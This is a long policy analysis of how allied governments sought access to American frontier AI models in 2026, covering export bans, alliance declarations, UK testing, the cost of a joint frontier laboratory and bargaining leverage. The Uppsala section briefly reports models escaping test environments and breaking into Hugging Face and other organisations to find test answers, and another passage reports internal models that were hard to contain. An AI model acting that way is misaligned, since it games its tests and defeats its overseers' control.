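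A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favours policies for growth over strict regulation, gathered 35 signatures that week. Helberg told the launch event that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The US government's ban on foreign users was then 13 days old. He also said there that Washington managed the release of its most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners would not come under attack. This would justify keeping a model from attackers, but the allies wanted it for the people defending their networks.

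The EU still had no access to Mythos 5 when the ban ended, though it could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to arrange regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesman said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. That ruled out one of the few concessions Washington plainly wanted from Brussels. An executive at Cohere, the Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were joining Pax Silica and working with American suppliers where possible, while planning to "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit from that strategy, but the description fits what the Europeans did in June.

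### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a retreat that Helberg convened. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. The technology includes software, components and manufacturing capabilities that a hostile country could use for military or intelligence purposes. The signatories also want stronger enforcement of national controls on both technology and infrastructure.

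The governments proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policies, the adoption of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The group on adoption would be a natural place to negotiate access to models. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the governments left open how they would carry out their commitments. In March, the State Department had announced $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much of this Congress had approved. The fund is for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, so it would not pay for access to models.

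The signatories stressed the importance of mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies, according to the Times of Oman's paraphrase. This is no firmer than the 2025 wording.

No EU country was among the ten. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would sign within days. But three days before the ceremony, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the text had met opposition in Europe. Several governments feared that it would let Washington impose restrictions on allies as it pleased, according to de Leeuw and Rezvani. The Dutch government, for example, would find it harder to refuse an American request to stop more of ASML's sales if it had promised to protect its chipmaking technology.

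When de Leeuw and Rezvani wrote, before a parliamentary debate scheduled for 10 December, the Netherlands had not yet signed, but they expected it to do so soon. By early December, there were no reports that Germany or Sweden had signed. Pax Silica's texts are declarations rather than treaties, so they do not need the Dutch parliament's approval and give the Netherlands no legal claim to anything.

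### Discussions at Evian and Ankara

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Evian, France, a few days after the June ban. Euronews covered the summit under the headline *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). Leaders raised access to models on the sidelines, according to USSC, a University of Sydney centre that studies the United States. Washington lifted the controls almost two weeks later for all countries at once, so the summit does not seem to have won any ally special treatment.

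Britain reportedly wanted something more durable than an exemption from one order, and USSC describes a British effort to secure access to future models through a list of approved countries. The Diffusion Framework had contained a similar list for chips and model weights. A list for model access would let a developer serve a British hospital without seeking US approval for that hospital, and the developer could prepare its customer checks in advance. But it would require US officials to trust every eligible organisation in a listed country, including those with weak security. There are no reports that US officials agreed to such a list.

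USSC suggests a system of tiers as an alternative. Only national security agencies and vetted organisations that use the models for defence would get the strongest ones, while the general public would get weaker ones. OpenAI already gives different users different levels of access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. USSC also proposes that independent experts check reports that users can bypass a model's safeguards, so that governments restrict the model only on evidence others can verify. Australia's new AI Safety Institute could help with this. The plan would suit Australia, which had waited two months for Mythos Preview even before the ban, but Washington would still decide who counted as vetted.

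NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the ban ended. Two days before the meeting, Stanciuc reported that European allies were demanding access but the official agenda would barely mention it. American agencies were already testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. That makes the model hard to share even within an alliance, because allies also spy on one another.

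### Government approval of early users

Until June, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who received their restricted models, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. By mid-July, both companies needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners, through a programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to CNBC, which cited two people familiar with the matter. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, and the June ban had given both companies good reason to comply.

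An Italian power company that wants early access to a new model therefore has to satisfy both an American company and the US government. There is no published procedure for appealing a refusal by the government.

The rules are also secret. In August the White House finished a framework for the voluntary testing in Trump's June order, but it had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

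Dean Ball, a former adviser on Trump's AI strategy, had predicted much of this. USSC quotes his forecast of a licensing regime that would be "informal, with no consistent rules". This is worse for allies than the Diffusion Framework in one respect, because there are no published rules. Under the Framework, a Polish minister could read how many chips Poland was allowed to import and object to the number. Now he cannot tell whether Polish users will get a new model a week or three months after American users.

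### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, probably had the best access to unreleased models of any allied body. It has no legal power to demand models, so it has relied on being useful to the companies that give it access.

The institute offers developers skilled testers at public expense. These testers try to get past a model's safeguards, measure how much it could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, and report the weaknesses privately so that the developer can fix them before release. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on ChatGPT Agent, and that some had led to fixes. The US government also benefited, because the institute and its American counterpart tested some models together in 2024.

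In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing a model with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

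Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. It said that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to add partners in the US and abroad.

The request delays British testing without forbidding it, so the harm depends on how long the American review takes. A one-week review would do little harm, but if the review lasts until release, British testers can no longer get flaws fixed beforehand, and British cyber defenders lose their head start on attackers.

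Some access continued. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November, and discussed the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). There is no public account of whether US officials reviewed that version first.

The institute had earned its access from the companies, which still had good reason to want its help. But that help counted for less once the White House controlled the timing, because the US government has its own testers.

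### Opening the Genesis programme to AUKUS partners

Australia and Britain might gain access to American computing power through AUKUS, their defence partnership with the United States. Trump's executive order of November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, which links the Department of Energy's supercomputers for AI research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all of them American, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) describes the order's one sentence on foreign partners as vague and proposes opening the programme to Australia and Britain.

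American companies join Genesis through cooperative research and development agreements, contracts that settle who owns the results and how to protect them. Sofi would extend similar agreements to the two allies. Projects in fields such as quantum computing and autonomous systems would be approved in advance. Officials would judge more exploratory research case by case, and Congress would be notified of the largest allocations of computing time. If Australia trained a model on its navy's sonar recordings, it would own the model, and technical safeguards would prevent the United States from using it without Australian consent.

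The plan faces practical obstacles. Australia and the United States do not recognise each other's security clearances, so both countries would have to vet each researcher. Australian start-ups that sell the same technology to banks and armed forces would have to meet additional export rules. Sofi concedes that the administration's current priorities may make the plan impossible.

The plan would give the allies computing power for their own military models, but no right to use Claude or GPT. It would also place their most sensitive data in American facilities under contracts with termination clauses. Sofi claims that the necessary computing power exists almost nowhere outside the department, which somewhat overstates the need for its machines. El Capitan, the fastest of them at the end of 2025, has about 44,000 main processors, less than a quarter as many as the AI chips at the commercial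 Colossus site in March 2025. The stronger argument for using the department's laboratories is that few commercial sites can handle classified data.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six days before the San Francisco ceremony, France hosted the signing of a declaration on AI safety known as the Paris Call. Early press reports listed six countries and ten companies as signatories, but the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine of each. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the US government did not.

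The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent testing where appropriate. Governments and companies also agreed to warn one another about serious incidents. Norway, for instance, could learn from British tests of a model it had never examined.

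None of this obliges a developer to supply anyone. The signatories say they want AI to be "widely available to all", but only in a preamble. The developers also promised to maintain ways of shutting their models down, which is sensible for safety but would not reassure a customer worried about being cut off.

Shared testing standards could indirectly help allies get access. If American officials accepted a British or Japanese evaluation as equal to their own, they would have less reason to make allies wait for an American one. But the US government would have to agree to accept those evaluations, and it did not sign.

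| Text | Signatories | Did the US sign? | Wording on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, about 25 by August 2026 | Yes | Signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Yes | General aim of expanding access to AI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Yes | General support for mutually beneficial access |
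| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | No | General aim of wide availability |

### Models that developers do not release

An ally on every approved list would still get only the models that developers choose to release. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

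If developers kept their best models to themselves, customers who contracted for the best model on sale would no longer get a frontier model. Most American companies would be in the same position, so allied businesses would not fall behind them as they might after a ban on foreign access. The developers would have the advantage, since they could use the models to write software and speed up their research. The US government might also get access that its allies did not.

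An agreement that covered this case would have to apply to models in internal use. The Paris Call partly does this, since developers promised that their shutdown mechanisms would also work during training and internal use. But they did not promise to tell any government that such a model exists. An ally could ask to be told, and to have its testers examine the model at the developer's site.

It could also ask for some of the benefits without the model itself. For example, Anthropic could run an internal model on the software that controls Europe's power grids and send the operators a list of the flaws it found. US officials might still want to see the list first, but they would have less reason to block it than the model, because the operators could use it only to attack systems that run the same software.

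## The price of a frontier laboratory and the cheaper substitutes, debated after June 2026

A country with its own frontier laboratory would not need a place on an American list of approved users. Days after the June ban, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated that a group of democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years. Other writers would rather spend the money on using AI well, because models a few months behind the frontier cost far less and can handle most tasks.

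### The budget

Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres, and claims only that his figures are within the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Billions of dollars | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, using 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support at home | 80 | Lower electricity bills, payments to host regions and to people who lose out |
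| Staff | 65 | Seven founders, 150 senior researchers and about 3,000 others |
| Existing AI companies | 25 | Roughly half of the sector in the member countries |
| Temporary compute | 25 | Rented chips and public supercomputers |
| Grid and power stations | 10 | New capacity to make up for what the project uses |
| Electricity | 3 | Running the data centres |
| American coding agents | 3 | Help with programming for the first 18 months |
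| **Total** | **486–511** | |

Some of the smaller items in Leicht's budget look wrong. He would pay the senior researchers $5–8 million a year each, or $3–5 billion in total over four years, but he budgets $10 billion for them. At $70 a megawatt-hour, his $3 billion for electricity would run 5 gigawatts of data centres for only about a year. These errors partly cancel out, and neither matters much in a budget this size.

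The $25 billion for existing companies is tight but possible. Mistral alone was valued at $14 billion in September 2025 (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*). On temporary compute, Leicht notes that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. At that price, $25 billion would rent a similar cluster for 20 months.

The project would also have to keep spending after the four years. If it replaced its chips every four years, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assume, it would soon face another bill of similar size. Leicht expects governments to subsidise the laboratory for some time after its first frontier model. He thinks that model would stay competitive for about three months.

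### How many chips

Dividing $275–300 billion by 3 million gives $92,000–100,000 per chip, including its share of the building and power equipment. That is high compared with HSBC's 2024 estimate for a rack, which works out at about $42,000 per chip. If computing equipment makes up 80% of the capital cost, as Bank of America estimates, the full cost would be about $52,000 per chip. Leicht expects the project to pay extra because it would be inexperienced and would have to outbid American companies for scarce chips.

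He arrived at the figure of 3 million chips by assuming that the project needs as much compute as one major American laboratory already has scheduled. The table below varies the number or price of the chips and holds the other $211 billion constant.

| Assumption | Chips and data centres, $ billion | Whole project, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht's estimate | 275–300 | 486–511 |
| 3 million chips at $52,000 each | 156 | 367 |
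| Half as many chips | 138–150 | 349–361 |
| Twice as many chips | 550–600 | 761–811 |
| As much compute as OpenAI had around the end of 2025 | 69–76 | 280–287 |

The last row uses an estimate of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That equals roughly 760,000 Blackwell chips. Even this smaller project would cost more than half of Leicht's total, although some other items, such as power stations, would shrink along with the data centres. It would also be well behind the leaders by the time it was running.

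Leicht's full order equals about 6.75 million H100s. Manufacturers could supply that over four years if they wanted to. Broadcom shipped Google chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The budget does not seem extravagant compared with what the laboratories now spend. The project would spend $75–81 billion a year on compute, including rentals. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If that spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it would overtake the project's in about six months. However, much of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers, and the project would have few of those at first. For the same reason, Leicht warns against comparisons with the largest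 cloud companies, whose combined AI investment was heading for nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

In an interview with Reed (2026) on 19 June, Leicht said he expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, it would have reached about $600 billion by December.

### Members, owners and deadlines

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts he could rely on them to join, because they depend on the United States for security and Washington could offer each a separate deal. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting a vote.

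The EU, Canada and Australia together produce well over $20 trillion a year, so they could afford $125 billion a year, which would be roughly half a percent of their output. But their finance ministries would have to borrow the money for a laboratory that has no customers and that the United States might try to stop.

A few founders would run the laboratory like a private company, with their staff spread over several cities. It would absorb teams from Mistral, Cohere and others, but not those companies' management or brands, which Leicht thinks have lost credibility with top researchers. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the laboratory and keep other officials out of its technical work. Governments would own most of the shares because they would take most of the early risk, and could later sell some to private investors.

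To stop members from leaving, Leicht would have them hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, and lose their shares if they left early. This should work well for money, and would avoid the trouble ITER had when the US Congress refused to pay. It would work less well for data centres, because a government that left could still seize the ones on its own territory.

Leicht expects a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. He hopes for a frontier model about two years after the project's launch. In the Carnegie model, though, a major data centre in Britain or Germany would not be running by then. Leicht answers that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months in 2022. Unless the members could build data centres that quickly, the project would have to reach the frontier mostly on rented machines.

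The laboratory would also need American help at first. Its programmers would want American coding agents, which do much of the work at the leading laboratories, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building rival ones. Leicht proposes protecting the chip supply by threatening to withhold materials and machines that American chip companies need.

He told Reed that the project probably won't go ahead, and he writes that some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is absurd. The budget is partly a test of whether governments that talk about AI sovereignty are willing to pay for it. He considers cheaper versions pointless, because a laboratory that falls short of the frontier would not solve the problem that justified building it.

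### What a training run costs

Six months later, Anthropic published a figure that makes frontier training look much cheaper. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in training algorithms.

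The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, but "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Mythos and Fable, the models that mattered most to the allies, may have used more. He guesses that the first Fable 5 used about three times as much.

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take one H100 about 70 million hours at 40% of its rated speed. At the $1.50 an hour that Tan and colleagues assumed, the run would cost about $100 million. Leicht's 3 million chips could do it in about ten hours if they all worked together.

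That does not mean he budgeted for far too many chips, because a $100 million training run is only about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter. The rest goes to serving customers, running the company's own coding agents, and experiments, including failed ones. Leicht similarly notes that the few million dollars Chinese models reportedly cost to train covers only the final run. Anthropic's figure shows that a country can afford to carry out a known recipe, but it doesn't include the cost of finding that recipe, work that a new laboratory would have to repeat or learn about from people it hired.

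Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says much of the recent improvement came from algorithms but compute is still important for research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A new laboratory using the same number of operations would therefore probably get a weaker model.

### Why followers gain more than a new leader

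Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to match a capability that another developer has already reached. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that this requirement falls about 60-fold a year on average, though a few models pull the average up and the median is about 16-fold. If the median is right, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train could be matched a year later with about 6×10<sup>24</sup>. JUPITER, the German supercomputer, could perform that many in about a week.

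A new leader gets less from this, because by the time it has matched last year's best model, its rivals have used the same improvements to build better ones. It also has to find the next improvement itself and pay for the failed experiments, while a follower can wait to see which methods work.

A follower can copy the leaders only in part. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many new methods help more in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer with little compute may gain much less from them than Anthropic does. The leaders are also becoming more secretive about their methods. When the testing organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment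 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The cost of running models is falling quickly too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on several tests in maths, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest, about 75-fold a year, soon after a model first reaches a score, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. A public service that can wait a year for a given level of performance therefore avoids the most expensive period.

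*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a smaller fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Both studies measure what customers pay, so part of the saving could disappear if AI companies are selling at a loss.

Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading developers' prices are falling so fast that open models are less of a threat to them than they seem. A government choosing on price alone might therefore still buy from an American company. The case for a national or open model has to rest on what would happen if that company stopped supplying the government.

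### Fast followers and open models

Two of the best-known followers outside the United States and China have raised a small fraction of Leicht's budget. The Dutch company ASML led a $2 billion funding round for Mistral in September 2025. In April 2026 Canada's Cohere formed a partnership with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Schwarz Group, a German retailer with a large stake in Aleph Alpha, promised $600 million in financing.

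That $600 million would cover less than a week of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. It would also pay for about six training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at $1.50 an hour, if the Canadian-German alliance spent it on nothing else. So a follower can afford to train a large model occasionally, but not to search for new methods on the scale of a frontier laboratory.

Mistral lets customers download many of its models, adapt them and run them on their own machines, even without an internet connection. According to Goldman, this appeals to companies and governments that are wary of depending on American or Chinese services. A bank can also train such a model on confidential data without sending it to a developer.

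The strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese, and at the end of 2026 they were some months behind the best American ones. Smaller models trail by more. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were up to a year behind the frontier. Users outside China also worry that Chinese models give the Chinese government's view of history and politics. That would matter to a foreign ministry, though perhaps not to a hospital using a model to summarise patient notes.

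A downloaded model would keep working in a cut-off only if the country had enough chips to run it and people who had already connected it to their systems. The country would also depend on foreign companies for new versions, which they could stop publishing at any time.

Public models are cheaper still, but weaker. Switzerland's Apertus is free to use, and anyone can inspect how its developers built it. Taylor and Tan concede that middle powers still have to close the gap between such models and the frontier. They think that if countries trained the basic model jointly, as in the Airbus for AI plan, companies such as Mistral could move up to 70% of their spending on this first stage of training to adapting and selling models. This could make several followers more useful for the same money, but would not by itself bring them to the frontier.

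### Would a follower help in a cut-off?

Leicht argues that a fast follower would be a poor use of a large public budget. A country can import the best American models as long as the United States keeps selling them. If the United States restricts them because they have become decisive for the economy and defence, the country will need a model of its own, but one that is some months behind will be no substitute.

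He adds that followers would fall further behind once the frontier closed, because they learn partly by using the best models and training on their answers, which they could no longer do. There is already some evidence of a hidden frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, and that the one from November is well ahead of Fable 5.2.

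But Leicht leaves out most of the cases between open access and a decisive, closed frontier.

| Situation | What users could still run | What an allied follower would add |
|---|---|---|
| American models stay available | The best models on sale | A better bargaining position |
| Washington withholds only the newest models, as in June 2026 | Older American models | Very little |
| All American services stop for a month | Open models, if they have chips and staff ready | A working service they could switch to |
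| All American services stop for years | Open models that gradually age | New versions, though probably further behind |

The June ban partly supports him. Anthropic's older models kept working, so few people would have switched to Mistral. A follower would be most useful if all American services stopped. That has never happened, but if it did, a hospital would much rather have last year's model than none, however far ahead the frontier was.

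Leicht is right that the specialists who defend power grids may need the best model. But a closed frontier would also keep the best models from most attackers. A defender with a good open model might then roughly match a criminal gang, though not a foreign state that had its own frontier model or had stolen one.

A follower also has to exist before a crisis, because a country could not build one in the weeks after losing access. Leicht partly accepts this. He would encourage followers through ordinary economic policy, and objects mainly to a large joint project that aims only for second place. Middle powers could support followers without such a project by guaranteeing Mistral or Cohere enough government business to keep a service running, which would cost far less than $500 billion.

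### Putting adoption first

Four months before *The Moonshot*, Leicht had argued for a different priority. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he and Dean Ball say that middle powers should focus on bringing imported AI into their governments and companies, which they think is the one race these countries could lead.

Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern make a similar case in RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*. They think models near the frontier are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, from shipbuilding to health care, if organisations change how they work. Some military systems are an exception. They propose that Britain and Canada jointly fund ready-to-use defence projects, buy AI together and share standards, testing and staff. A Canadian company could then sell to both governments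 after one set of tests instead of two.

Much depends on how quickly an advantage in AI becomes an advantage in the rest of the economy. Leicht told Reed that if a new material takes two years to reach production, discovering it a few months early may not matter much. The lead would matter more if factories also became highly automated, because the country ahead could test each product and start on the next one sooner. So far, good models trail the best ones by much less time than it takes to build factories and get products approved, which favours the argument for adoption.

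Adoption can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the models. Leicht thinks countries will need more flexible labour markets so that workers can move to tasks AI does badly. If a government protects existing jobs, he expects its companies to lose business to foreign competitors and then dismiss far more people at once. He offers no data for this, and workers could reasonably ask who would support them while they move.

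A country that uses AI more also has more to lose if its access is cut off. Leicht and Ball recognise this, and the first problem they list is how to guarantee access to imported models by contract and other means. Some of the work of adopting AI would still be useful after a change of supplier. A health service that has put its records in order and trained its doctors could use another model, though it would have to test the new one. Adoption and a fallback model are therefore complementary, and a government could reasonably pay for both before considering a frontier laboratory.

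### The Uppsala proposal

Neither adoption nor a fallback gives a country much influence over how developers train the best models. *Access is Not Safety*, an article by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey published by Uppsala University, argues that such influence matters as much as access. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

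Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that middle powers develop frontier models together, building on the Oxford-led memo, to which they contributed. A few countries would start by sharing costs and decisions, and others would join once the arrangements worked. Sweden could offer low-carbon electricity and researchers, while another member might bring more chips. The members would decide what behaviour to reward in training and how fast to proceed. They acknowledge that joint ownership would not automatically make the laboratory safer, but it could give the members more freedom to put safety before speed.

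Their new argument is that distributed training, which splits a run between sites, has improved enough that several countries could in principle pool their chips and electricity. This matters because no single European site has enough power for the largest training runs. They caution that nobody has demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. Pooling also wouldn't add any chips, and Europe has only about a tenth as much working AI compute as the United States.

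Anthropic's figure for training makes the proposal somewhat more plausible. If many strong models need fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, one large European site could do the final run without distributed training. The other sites could run the experiments, most of which are separate jobs that don't need to share a machine. The members would still have much less compute for research than the American laboratories, so they would find it easier to build a good model somewhat behind the frontier than a leading one.

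The safety argument has a similar limit. Members would control their own model, but an American model could still escape and attack a Swedish company. To reduce that risk, members would need influence over American developers. A joint laboratory might help by giving them skilled testers and proof that safer methods work, but only if its models were good enough for the leading developers to take the results seriously. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give no budget or date for reaching that point.

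## How much leverage allies have, as argued in 2026

Most routes to access end in negotiation with an American company or the US government. An ally's success depends partly on what each side would have left if the talks failed. Writers on middle powers disagreed about this throughout 2026, and a standard result from economics helps show where they differ.

### How two sides split a bargain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational parties would divide the gain from an agreement. In the simplest case, each side receives its outside option (what it would have without the agreement) plus half of what the agreement adds to the two sides' combined total.

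Suppose an agreement on AI access is worth 100 in total. Without it, the ally could get 20 from weaker models, and the supplier could get 30 by selling the same capacity to other customers. The agreement therefore adds 50. If the two sides split that gain equally, the ally gets 45 and the supplier gets 55. The table varies what each side could get without an agreement. All the numbers, here and in the table, are invented.

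| Situation | Ally's outside option | Supplier's outside option | Gain to split | Ally receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| The ally prepares a better fallback model | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| The ally can hold up chipmaking machines at a chokepoint | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Holding up the machines also costs the ally 6 | 14 | 20 | 66 | 47 |
| The US retaliates, raising the ally's cost to 15 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 42.5 |

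The ally always receives (100 + its own outside option − the supplier's outside option) ÷ 2. A threat therefore improves the ally's terms only if carrying it out would hurt the supplier more than the ally. In the last row, the ally has a real chokepoint, but threatening to use it leaves the ally worse off than making no threat.

The fallback and the chokepoint look equally good in the second and third rows, but the fallback is safer. If the talks fail, the ally with a fallback has 30, while the ally with a chokepoint has at most 20.

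In later work, the economist Ken Binmore and others argued that if the two sides can keep haggling during a dispute, the option of walking away for good has no effect unless it beats the deal on offer. How well each side gets by in the meantime matters more. A government would therefore strengthen its position with a fallback that a hospital can switch to within a day, but would gain little from a plan to build one within two years.

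Some fallbacks could also provoke the supplier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht considered what would happen if middle powers released an open model that trailed the frontier. He doubted that the Americans would like the idea, because their companies would have about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it, and terrorists could download the free model. Allies could avoid both objections by keeping the model on their own machines, but they would then have to pay for it without outside users.

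### What makes a threat credible

These numbers depend on the supplier believing the threat. The supplier has reason to doubt it, because an ally that stopped selling chipmaking machines would lose revenue and get fewer AI chips for its own data centres. Once talks had failed, the ally would gain little by carrying out the threat.

The threat must also be proportionate to the harm. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that a handful of American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model in late May 2026, and predicts similar delays for later models. No government would stop chip production because its banks got a model two months late. A government facing that kind of delay needs smaller penalties that it would actually use, such as slower permits for the developer's next data centre or a preference for other suppliers in public contracts.

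A developer can cut off access to a model within hours, whereas an embargo on new chipmaking machines would mainly reduce chip production a year or more later, because chip factories already have most of the machines they need. Refusing repairs and spare parts would hurt sooner, and so would withholding memory chips, which every AI chip needs. Many of the affected factories are in Taiwan, so the embargo would hurt another middle power before it hurt the United States.

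Suppose a cut-off immediately starts doing 10 units of damage a month to the ally, while the ally's embargo does the United States no harm for a year. The ally would lose 120 units before the embargo began to work. If a fallback model prevented 80% of the damage, the ally would lose only 24. Fallbacks and chokepoints work better together because the fallback helps the ally hold out until the embargo takes effect.

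The United States could use that time to find other suppliers. ASML's most advanced machines have no rival, and developing one would take years, so substitution would do little to weaken the first threat, but it would weaken later ones. Europe paid for its own rocket partly because of American restrictions on launching the Symphonie satellite, and an embargo on chipmaking machines would give the United States a similar reason to pay for its own.

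The United States could retaliate in areas other than AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the United States has increasingly used its economic and security leverage to extract concessions from partners, and Britain has already faced a tariff threat over its digital services tax. A country that depends on American troops or intelligence has even more to lose, and American officials know this when they judge whether that country's threat is serious.

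The US could also break up a coalition by making one member a separate offer. Leicht gives the example of Britain, which might find it hard to refuse large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Suppose five allies would each gain 5 by standing together, but only one of them has a chokepoint. The US could offer that country 8 to leave, much less than the 25 it would have to concede to the group. The other four could keep that country in the coalition by giving it a little more than 3 of their combined gain of 20, but they would have to agree on this before the American offer arrived. Leicht proposes that members pay in money at the start, but this would not fully solve the problem, because each government would still decide whether its companies may export a machine.

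A threat also has to reach decision-makers before they decide. Leicht argues that the US government did not seriously consider its allies when it shut down Fable 5, and he doubts that economic interdependence truly constrains the current administration. If he is right, leverage would be more useful for regaining access than for preventing its loss.

### Davidson's plan to trade support for access

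Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from a more extreme forecast than most. He thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States could then produce as much as 99% of the world's output. Until then, he argues, the United States needs allies to help it beat China. He thinks allies should support it and insist in return on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

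Davidson suggests several ways allies could make it harder to refuse them access. They could host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, buy so much AI that developers would not want to lose them as customers, and invest billions or even trillions in the developers once their shares are on the market. He points out that data centres abroad would also strengthen the companies in disputes with the US government. This is attractive because it would give the allies a partner inside the American system. But a company in a stronger position would not necessarily defy an order, and Anthropic complied with the June order within hours.

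If the United States still refused, Davidson proposes that allies turn to China. They would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead of the United States, and to withdraw diplomatic and military support. He admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable, and says it would work only if turning to China were a credible alternative.

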